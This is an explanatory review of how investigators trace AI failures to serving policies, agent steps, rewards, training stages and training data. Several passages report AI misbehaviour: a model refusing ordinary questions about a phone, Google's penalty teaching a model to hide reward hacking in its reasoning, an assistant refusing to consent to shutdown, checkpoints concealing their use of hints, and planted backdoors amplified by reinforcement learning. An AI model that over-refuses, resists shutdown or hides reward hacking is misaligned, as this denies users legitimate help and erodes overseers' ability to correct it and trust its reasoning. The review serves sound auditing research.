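If the company wants its service to produce a different set of probabilities, Q, it can choose s(w) = ln(Q(w)/P(w)). The exponential then cancels the logarithm, which leaves P(w) × Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w). A second company could train a model whose weights produce Q directly and serve it with no policy. The two services would give each answer equally often, so no number of questions could distinguish them. This requires only that P gives some probability to every token that Q does, and language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability.

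Suppose a chatbot's weights are equally likely to recommend either of two brands. A policy that multiplies the first brand's probability by 1.6 and the second's by 0.4 changes the split to 80% and 20%. Another chatbot might recommend the brands in the same proportions because its training data contained better reviews of the first. An auditor could show that both chatbots favour the first brand, but not whether someone had paid for that preference.

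The policy can also change from day to day. A finding that a model is biased may therefore be true of the service on the day of the test and false a week later, even though the weights are the same. Such changes also help explain why the researchers who tracked models on OpenRouter could date many changes but identify the causes of very few. Camargo argues that auditors should record the date and configuration as well as the model's name.

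The proof shows that a suitable policy always exists, but not that it would be practical to build. To imitate a very different model on every question, a policy would in effect have to contain that model. Camargo presents no evidence that any major company secretly steers its chatbot in this way. Still, the proof means that an auditor needs some information besides the outputs of one service.

An auditor with a reference copy of the weights could test many explanations by sending that copy the same prompts. An outsider can sometimes make a similar comparison using a second seller of the same model. In late August 2025, for example, someone who found stray Thai characters in answers from Anthropic's own API, but none from the same model on Bedrock, would have had good reason to suspect the servers, provided both services ran the same weights. Camargo also suggests signed records that tie each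 answer to particular weights, policies and code. These records would show that the declared components had run, but not that they were acceptable.

### When several suppliers build one system

A company with full control of its own software may still lack access to the rest of the system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer service chatbot with several parties involved. One organisation supplies the model, another runs it on its servers, a third adds filters and company documents, and the users add their own settings. Each party usually sees and controls only its own part.

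In another of their examples, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A classifier bought from another company classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, a language model writes a response to the crisis, and the system files a formal report. The classifier might have labeled the original sentence harmless without the added messages, and the language model's response was reasonable given its input. Testing each component separately could therefore miss the failure, while testing the whole chatbot would reveal the failure but not its cause.

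Neumann and Singh compare such systems to a blended soup, whose ingredients can't easily be separated once something tastes wrong. They propose tracking how data changes as it passes from one component to the next. They offer an argument without experiments, and some systems are easier to separate than the comparison suggests. For example, if the chatbot's owner can replay the employee's message without the added history, a single run may tell them a lot. Replacing another company's classifier or model is harder and may require the supplier's help.

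Problems like these also occur within a single company. Anthropic's caching bug involved the interaction between Claude Code's handling of context, the API and the model's reasoning feature, all of which Anthropic controlled.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

An agent may take dozens of steps, and several agents may work on one task. Its developers usually want to know which step to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by a counterfactual:

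step t is decisive if the run failed, but would have succeeded with step t corrected

The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later ones adjust to the correction. If correcting either of two steps would have made the run succeed, the earlier one counts under the definition. This convention gives a single answer, but a developer might find the later step easier to repair.

Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts read the logs and marked the responsible agent and step, which took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled these by discussion. The definition is causal, but the labels record what the experts believed would have happened if a step had been corrected. The paper does not describe rerunning the systems with the corrected steps, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask.

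In 2025, the best method for having language models read the same logs named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models found the exact step in 43% to 52% of the shorter runs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, so the range for longer runs would be 7 to 11 correct answers. *DeFA* (2026) reports results on all 184 cases for three models asked to check one step at a time. They found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases and came within three steps of it in about 60%, which may be close enough to save a developer some reading.

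Zheng and colleagues also studied the internal activations of smaller models. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the faulty step from the activations of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The classifier was right in 48% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. They conclude that the activations contain information about the failure that is missing from the model's answers. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, so it may also have learned patterns in how the annotators labelled them.

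A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids the uncertain labels by using deliberately created failures. Its developers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. According to *ReCast* (2026), this produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the benchmark's single-agent runs because judges already score close to the maximum on them.

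*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that high scores on inserted errors can be misleading. In two of the systems in Who&When Pro, a word-counting classifier found the inserted error in 95% to 100% of runs, even though it read each step's reasoning in isolation and so could not check whether a step contradicted an earlier one. In one of these systems, a text-game agent, the written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

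Xu and Gao then trained two small models on the benchmark's labels for this agent. Both scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points more than GPT-4.1, which had no such training. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about four. The trained models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped.

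On another benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural failures, a similar word-counting classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The two types of failure came largely from different kinds of task, which may explain some of the gap. Benchmark developers can be sure of the cause of an error they inserted, but the insertion may leave traces that a natural error lacks.

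Some auditing tools now offer this sort of diagnosis as a feature. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) developed one such tool, *AgentAudit*, at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. It reads the full record of a run and scores ten aspects of it, such as planning, memory and choice of tools. It also names a primary cause, any secondary causes and a confidence level. Nag and colleagues tested it on five models, running each model once on each of nine tasks, but did not measure how often the named causes were right. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was also one of the five models tested and received the highest score.

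Some of AgentAudit's labels are implausible. On a trip-planning task that contained no attack, it gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scores of 91 and 90 out of 100, yet classified both as agents that understand a malicious instruction and carry it out.

### Breaking a tool at random

An investigator who suspects that a tool caused a failure can break the tool on purpose and measure what happens. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave eight models a calculator and 500 arithmetic word problems, each attempted twice. Every calculator result had a 15% chance of being slightly wrong, for example off by one or with two digits swapped. The models were not told about these errors.

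Comparing runs that contained a fault with runs that did not would attribute to the calculator some failures caused by the difficulty of the problem. Runs with more calls are more likely to contain a fault. If each call has a 15% chance of a fault, the chance of at least one is 28% with two calls (1 − 0.85²) and 96% with 20. Models make many calls when they are stuck on a problem or repeating themselves, and they would often fail those problems even without a fault.

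Adeniji and colleagues therefore sorted the runs by whether the first call was faulty. Chance alone decided this, before the fault could affect how many calls the model made, so the two groups should be alike in everything else, as in a clinical trial. For the model Nemotron 3 Ultra, the obvious comparison gave a gap of about 26 percentage points in accuracy, and the first-call comparison gave 8.4. These were the results for all eight models:

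| Model | Accuracy, first call correct | Accuracy, first call faulty | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.2% | 90.1% | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 88.0% | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.9% | 86.6% | 7.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 87.7% | 79.3% | 8.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.6% | 82.9% | 8.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.7% | 81.8% | 9.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8% | 75.8% | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.4% | 23.6% | 53.9 |

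The effects come from unrounded figures. Gemma's 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 11.0 points once the researchers allow for the repeated problems, so its true effect could be zero. The intervals for the models other than Llama overlap too much to rank those models. Later calls could be faulty in both groups, so the effect is that of a bad first result, not of having a faulty calculator instead of a perfect one.

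The models with small effects had often corrected the calculator's errors. Some repeated the calculation, while others used the right number without mentioning the error. An automated check missed these unmentioned corrections because it looked for repeated calls. Llama never repeated a calculation and used the wrong value in 63% of the cases that the researchers could classify.

These effects do not carry over to other tasks. Adeniji and colleagues also gave five of the models chemistry questions that required them to look up molecular energies, which they could not work out themselves. The models used a wrong retrieved value in 681 of 702 cases, and when the first lookup was faulty, accuracy fell to between 2% and 4%. They also used 63% of the same calculator's wrong results on chemistry, up from 11% on arithmetic. The faults differed slightly between the two tasks, so the exact increase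 is uncertain.

Repeated runs sometimes disagreed, even with the randomness setting at zero. The researchers happened to run 432 of the arithmetic questions twice on gpt-oss-20b under identical conditions, and in 8% of them one answer was right and the other wrong. If an investigator changes a component, replays a failed run once and sees it succeed, the success may be due to chance rather than the change.

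The servers also caused failures. On the chemistry task, gpt-oss-20b sometimes requested several lookups at once, and the server returned the request as plain text instead of carrying it out. This ended 359 runs. In the test without deliberate faults, the model would have scored 52% based only on final answers, but it scored 97% on the runs that the server handled properly.

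## Tracing a failure to rewards and training stages

If a failure persists after investigators have replaced the prompt, the harness and the servers, the cause is probably in the model's weights, and therefore in its training. Restoring an old system prompt takes minutes, but undoing one part of training requires training the model again, so investigators often start with existing training records, such as reward scores and saved checkpoints.

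### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated its models' habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for the check to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

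OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. Word counts like these are easy to trust because a text search finds every mention without a classifier. But they do little to identify the cause, since a new model differs from the old one in many ways.

With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and OpenAI found that they clustered in one setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". If 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions, they would divide like this:

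| | Responses | Mentions | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2,500 | 200 | 80 |
| Everything else | 97,500 | 100 | 1.03 |

Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as elsewhere (80/1.03), whatever the total number of mentions.

OpenAI reasoned that a habit reflecting a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is sensible, but the clustering is still a correlation. For example, people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. The setting also added a system prompt with the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts OpenAI published don't mention goblins, but they could encourage whimsical metaphors.

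### Comparing the reward scores

OpenAI suspected that it had amplified the habit when it trained its models to follow personality instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs for the same task, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

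Comparing outputs for the same task gives better evidence than the clustering, because it removes differences in what users asked about. The evidence is still correlational, since the outputs with goblins may have been more playful in general, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. This makes little difference to how the habit grew, though, because training raises the probability of the whole output, including any words in it.

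A simplified model of training shows how even a small preference can add up. Suppose each training step multiplies an output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and that outputs with a goblin score d points more than the others. Then:

new odds of a goblin = old odds × e^(η × d)

Here η is the strength of each step. If η is 1 and d is 0.02, one step raises the odds by 2%, but 100 steps multiply them by e², or about 7.4. A word that appeared in one output in 1,000 would then appear in about seven in 1,000.

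OpenAI doesn't report how large the score difference was or how many datasets it examined. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with a higher score in 16 of them. A reward that was equally likely to favour or disfavour goblins in each dataset would favour them in at least 16 of 21 about 1% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence of a real preference if OpenAI had tested one reward signal chosen in advance, but weaker evidence if it had picked the most suspicious of many. OpenAI suspected personality training before it made the comparison, which makes a coincidence less likely.

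Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt

The formula treats each kind of prompt separately. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the formula would predict goblins only with that prompt. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, and a habit it learns in one setting can spread to others.

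To look for this, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of outputs with the prompt, they might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

Adding or removing the prompt shows how much the prompt contributes at any point in training, but OpenAI didn't vary the reward. If another reward signal or a batch of training examples had made creature words more likely everywhere, the two rates could also have risen together. The result therefore fits OpenAI's explanation that the habit spread from the Nerdy training, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause.

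### How the next model inherited the habit

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins, so the model starts to mention them more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the word even more likely. Suppose reinforcement learning doubles the rate of goblins from one output in 1,000 to two. A later model that learns from those outputs may start at two, and another round with the same reward could raise the rate to four.

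When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The retirement was an intervention on the live product, but it had no comparison group. In the example with 300 mentions, the total would have dropped to about 103 if former Nerdy users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else. The fall supports the view that the setting was producing many of the mentions, but it can't show why the model had learned to respond to the setting that way.

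GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. The habit could have come through the reused outputs, the reward signal if OpenAI was still using it, or both. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as telling the model never to talk about certain creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Users could compare Codex with and without it to measure how well it suppressed the habit, but this would not show where the habit came from.

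### The experiment that is missing

For later models, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, so a drop in goblins won't show which change was responsible. To separate them, OpenAI could have started from one checkpoint and trained four copies:

| | Creature examples kept | Creature examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Nerdy reward kept** | Original training | Effect of the data |
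| **Nerdy reward removed** | Effect of the reward | Effect of both |

OpenAI reports no training run without the reward, even on a small model. Its explanation is still probably right, because the reward comparison, the clustering and the spread during training all support it, and the mechanism is simple. It is also better supported than OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o sycophancy update, for which the company published no comparable analysis of reward scores. But OpenAI calls its finding the "root cause", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Without the reward, the model might have mentioned goblins less often, or it might still have picked up most of the habit from older outputs.

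This was also an easy case, because a text search can find "goblin" in millions of training outputs but can't find flattery or deception.

### Google's accidental penalty

In a case Google reported in October 2026, it had the advantage of already knowing what had gone wrong in training. It had accidentally let a penalty for reward hacking affect a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task properly. A penalty that affects the reasoning can teach a model to hide its reward hacking.

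The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes Google's analysis of a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 hacks at the start of the run.

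Comparing the start and end of one run can't isolate the penalty's effect, because a model may hack more as training goes on even without the penalty. Google therefore looked at a comparable run after it had hidden the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is much closer to an ablation than anything in the goblin case, and it is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in hacking-related words. The quoted passage gives no matching figures for the hacks themselves, so it doesn't show how much of the 26% rise the penalty caused.

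Google knew what mistake it had made and measured the effects, whereas OpenAI started with a failure, as most audits of deployed systems do, and searched for its cause among many rewards and datasets.

### Comparing checkpoints

An investigator who has saved copies of a model from different points in its training can give each one the same test. The effect of a training stage is then estimated by subtraction:

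change at a stage = failure rate after the stage − failure rate before it

Unlike the shares of a failure attributed to two interacting changes, these differences always add up to the total change, because each stage begins where the previous one ended. But each difference measures a stage's effect only at its actual place in the sequence, and the same stage might have had a different effect on a model with a different training history.

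Much of the published work uses Olmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers release checkpoints from several stages of training. After pre-training, a typical version goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

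*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tests whether Olmo 3 follows a hint about the answer and whether it admits doing so. The test used 100 difficult questions that all four checkpoints could usually answer correctly, so differences between checkpoints were less likely to reflect a lack of ability. The model followed hints most often after SFT. After DPO it followed them less often but concealed its use of them slightly more, presenting the hinted answer as its own reasoning. RLVR reduced hint-following further without making the model more open about it. An engineer trying to reduce the concealment would therefore look at the DPO stage first.

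An audit's conclusion can depend on which checkpoints it compares. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) describes tests of Olmo 3 on 76 tasks for instrumental convergence, the tendency to pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as power or self-preservation. The model showed this behaviour on 25.0% of tasks after SFT, 38.2% after DPO and 46.1% after 200 steps of RLVR, but on fewer than 25% by the end of RLVR. Someone who compared only the models before and after RLVR would have concluded that it reduced the behaviour, and missed the rise during the first 200 steps.

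Small test sets make such patterns uncertain. Between SFT and DPO, the model started to show the behaviour on 18 tasks and stopped on eight. If each of those 26 tasks had been equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The rise at DPO could therefore plausibly be due to chance.

Comparing checkpoints can trace even a large, clear change only to a whole training stage. DPO, for instance, changes the data, training objective and settings together, and the comparison can't separate their effects. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls such comparisons "observational" for this reason. In its tests of Olmo 2, failures to recall information fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, then to 49 and 48 after the next two stages. Most of the improvement came at SFT, but these results don't establish when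 the model formed the internal representation it used.

A model's output can also change while its internal information stays largely intact. During 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, another Olmo model's recall fell from 59% to 51%. A separate classifier's success at reading the correct information from the model's activations showed no clear trend. The model may have kept the information and become worse at using it, although the lack of a trend doesn't prove this.

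Results from one model may not apply to another. Murray and colleagues followed the odd habits that Tülu 3 had learned in SFT through its later training stages. The habits generally didn't disappear, but they sometimes grew and sometimes weakened, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. To study reward-seeking, Apollo Research and OpenAI took checkpoints from different points in reinforcement learning, trained them on invented documents about what the grader and another authority, such as the users, wanted, and looked at whom the models tried to please. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried this on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and could not reproduce their effect.

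A failure may become visible at a later training stage than the one that introduced it. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) planted a hidden behaviour during SFT. It almost never appeared until later reinforcement learning made it common, even though the data and rewards for that stage were unaltered. Comparing checkpoints would show nearly all of the increase happening during reinforcement learning, but removing the poisoned SFT examples would also have prevented it. An investigator who looked for faults only in the reinforcement learning stage would have found nothing wrong with its data or rewards.

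## Tracing a failure to training data

Comparing checkpoints can show which stage of training introduced a failure, but that stage may contain hundreds of thousands of examples. To find out whether a suspect group of examples caused the failure, an investigator would ideally retrain the model without them, changing nothing else, and compare how often the two models fail.

Few investigators have the resources to run many of these comparisons. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from about 940,000 examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so testing each one separately would take about 940,000 training runs. One run per test might not be enough, because training is partly random and two runs on the same data can produce models that behave slightly differently. According to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), correcting for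 this noise substantially reduces the compute needed to check claims about training data, but the checks still require retrained models.

Testing one example at a time can also miss causes that involve many examples. If 50 examples produce the same habit, removing any one of them may change nothing, because the other 49 still produce it.

Investigators usually start with training data attribution, which scores each training example by how much it seems to have contributed to a behaviour. They can then remove the highest-scoring examples together and retrain once.

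### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what retraining would do without actually retraining. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, define the influence of a training example z on a behaviour f as:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ stands for the model's trained parameters.
- f(θ) is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the average log-probability that the model gives to a set of flattering answers.
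- L(z, θ) is the loss on example z, which is high when the model predicts the example badly.
- ∇ is the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The ᵀ turns the list on its side so that the multiplication produces a single number.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

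The formula is easiest to read from right to left. If training had given example z slightly more weight, the parameters would have moved in the direction that lowers the loss on z, which is −∇L(z, θ). H⁻¹ adjusts this movement for its effect on the loss over the whole dataset, allowing large moves where that loss is nearly flat and small ones where it curves sharply. Multiplying by ∇f(θ)ᵀ converts the movement into a change in behaviour. A positive influence score means that more weight on z would strengthen the behaviour. Removing z from a dataset of N examples takes away a weight of 1/N, so the predicted effect is the score divided by N, with the sign reversed.

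For example, suppose a model with one parameter, θ, learns the average of ten numbers, nine of them 0 and one of them 10, so θ is 1 after training. If the loss is ½(θ − z)², then H is 1 and the gradient for the number 10 is 1 − 10 = −9. If f is θ itself, the influence of the 10 is 9, so the formula predicts that removing it would lower θ by 9/10, or 0.9. Retraining on the nine zeros actually lowers θ by 1.

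The estimate is good here because the loss has a simple bowl shape and training reached the bottom. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that large models usually violate both assumptions. Developers rarely train a model until its loss stops falling. The loss can also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case the formula is not well defined. Engineers can add a small constant to H to make the calculation possible, but this changes what the result estimates. The formula also extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight to removing the example completely.

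The size of H is another obstacle, since for a model with seven billion parameters it would have 49 billion billion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) on models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer of the model separately and replaces the layer's part of H with a product of two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full table would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small tables have about 34 million between them. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along each main direction of the product.

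*Usable XAI* (2024) gives the formula that programmers use in practice. In the notation above, it is a sum over the layers l:

influence ≈ −Σ ∇f(θₗ)ᵀ (Gₗ + λₗI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₗ)

Here Gₗ is the approximate curvature of layer l, λₗ is the added constant, and I is the identity matrix.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study an answer in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages only shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. This suggests that the larger model drew on stories about survival and farewell, but the researchers did not test this by retraining it without those stories. They could search only a fraction of the pre-training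 data, and found influence spread over many passages. They acknowledge that influence functions poorly match the results of retraining in neural networks, and expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training.

### Probes and concept vectors

Another approach compares activations, which takes less compute because it requires no gradients. Researchers look for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a behaviour, for example by averaging the activations for flattering answers and subtracting the average for neutral ones. They then use this direction as a probe, running the model on each training example and scoring the example by how far its activations point in that direction.

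Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine a probe with an influence function. Their method keeps the formula but changes what f measures:

f(θ) = v · a(x)

Here v is the direction for a concept, such as "evil", and a(x) is the model's activations for a test input x. Influence functions usually measure the loss on one answer, which can favour training examples that share its vocabulary. In one test, a model recommended revenge with a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence traced it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

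Concept Influence is as slow as ordinary influence functions because it still uses H⁻¹. If H is replaced by the identity matrix, and the calculation ignores how activations depend on the weights, what remains is close to a simple probe. Kowal and colleagues tested two such scores:

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

vector filter = v · a(x, y)

In these formulas, x is a training prompt, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the answer the model would already give. The projection difference measures how far the training answer differs from the model's own answer. The vector filter leaves out y′, so it runs faster but can give high scores to examples that teach the model nothing new. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 seconds, and Concept Influence 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare H⁻¹.

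To check the scores, Kowal and colleagues retrained models on datasets that were half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Data like this can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. Removing the data that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the "evil" behaviour the most. The scores that take little compute worked well when the bad data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mistakes in school mathematics, which has no obvious connection with evil.

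### Reading the training data

An investigator can also have a language model read every training example and rate how strongly each one displays the behaviour. This requires the training data but not the audited model's weights. Sometimes a keyword search is enough. After finding that Tülu 3 refused to answer ordinary questions about the iPhone 13, Murray and colleagues searched its fine-tuning data for the phone's name and found several examples in which the assistant declined to give technical details about it.

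A judge that searches training data for examples of a behaviour can miss what triggers it. Tülu 3, for example, sometimes wrote code for people who hadn't asked for any. Its training data contained plenty of code, but nearly all of it was appropriate, so a judge searching for unneeded code would have found little. TURF, a tracing tool from Murray and colleagues, instead searches for the feature of the prompt that the model has learned to associate with the behaviour.

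TURF first has a language model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every answer, then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups with similar meanings. To trace a failure, it takes four steps:

1. One model describes the faulty answer without being told what was wrong with it, and another picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure. If one model did both jobs, it tended to repeat the complaint, such as "didn't follow instructions".
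2. For each chosen description, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of answers in the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with those answers and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions appears.
4. It compares these counts with the descriptions of the prompt that caused the failure. The one whose group has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

The trigger for the unneeded code was "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate", for example, appeared about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding dataset. The counts are correlations, so a feature that is common throughout the data could score highly without being the trigger.

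Murray and colleagues therefore tested some of the explanations. Tülu 3 had learned to deny true statements about inventions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't. Its training data included about 11,000 prompts that taught it to push back against users, about 250 of which corrected false claims in the same format, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?". The researchers trained models with different numbers of these corrections. Removing the corrections, or adding examples that accepted true claims, made the models deny fewer true inventions, and they still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts also made the models less likely to contradict users, so the 250 corrections were not the only cause.

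The model also tended to end answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appeared in more than 100,000 training examples, including 93% of those with parts labelled "1." and "2.". Models trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it, which rules out pre-training as the source.

These tests are ablations, since they change the training data and measure the result, but they don't cover the training stages after SFT. Some of the other evidence is weaker. Murray and colleagues noticed that one mathematics dataset combined LaTeX, a notation for formulas, with calls to a software tool that Tülu 3 cannot run. When they added LaTeX to other problems without changing the meaning, the model's use of the tool rose by 50% and its accuracy fell because it made up the tool's output. The experiment confirms that LaTeX triggers this behavior, but only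 retraining could confirm which data caused it.

### Harmful compliance in Olmo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces a more serious failure in a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2. After SFT, the model refused requests such as "Write a message spreading false information about a competitor (no more than 50 words)". After direct preference optimisation (DPO), it complied with that request in 95 of 100 attempts, but it refused every time when the word limit was removed.

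Nobody had planted this failure. To trace it, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the model refused before DPO and complied afterwards. They fed both answers through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted one set of average activations from the other. For each example in the DPO data, they made the same comparison between the accepted and rejected answers:

behaviour vector = activations for the new answer − activations for the old answer

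example vector = activations for the accepted answer − activations for the rejected answer

An example gets a high score if its vector points in nearly the same direction as the average behaviour vector. Most of the top examples were requests for crude or sexual comedy in which the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated the DPO training:

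| Change to the DPO data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring examples, out of 378,000 | 63% |
| Keep them, but switch the accepted and rejected answers | 78% |
| Remove all examples involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The 63% is the best measure of what the flagged examples contributed, because removing them teaches the model nothing new. Switching the answers teaches it to refuse in similar cases, which may account for part of the 78%. The switch also slightly reduced the model's score on a mathematics test. Reaching 84% probably required removing far more data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the examples would have included an answer from at least one of the four models.

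Removing 30,000 examples chosen by the probe reduced harmful answers more than removing the same number chosen by an AI judge or a gradient-based method. In the smallest test, both alternatives did better than the probe. Scoring the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, for which Goodfire generated 8,000 prompts and, according to its description of the procedure, about 3.2 million answers.

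### When removing the flagged data made no difference

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee and two colleagues published *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, which describes a similar attempt with Olmo 3. They started from a checkpoint taken just before SFT and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples. They then chose seven behaviours that were more common after the training:

- using bold type and other structured formatting
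- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical theories
- leaning towards liberal views
- favouring the positions of China's government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests

For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee scored the examples with several methods, including EK-FAC, a probe, activation differences and an AI judge. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared it with one retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. Except for refusal, the targeted removals generally worked no better than random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model validate feelings any less. The probe for ethical theories seemed to be an exception, but the model retrained after that removal had barely learned to act as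 an assistant and scored low on every behaviour.

They also deleted the markers for bold type from every training example, but the model used bold in just as many answers as before.

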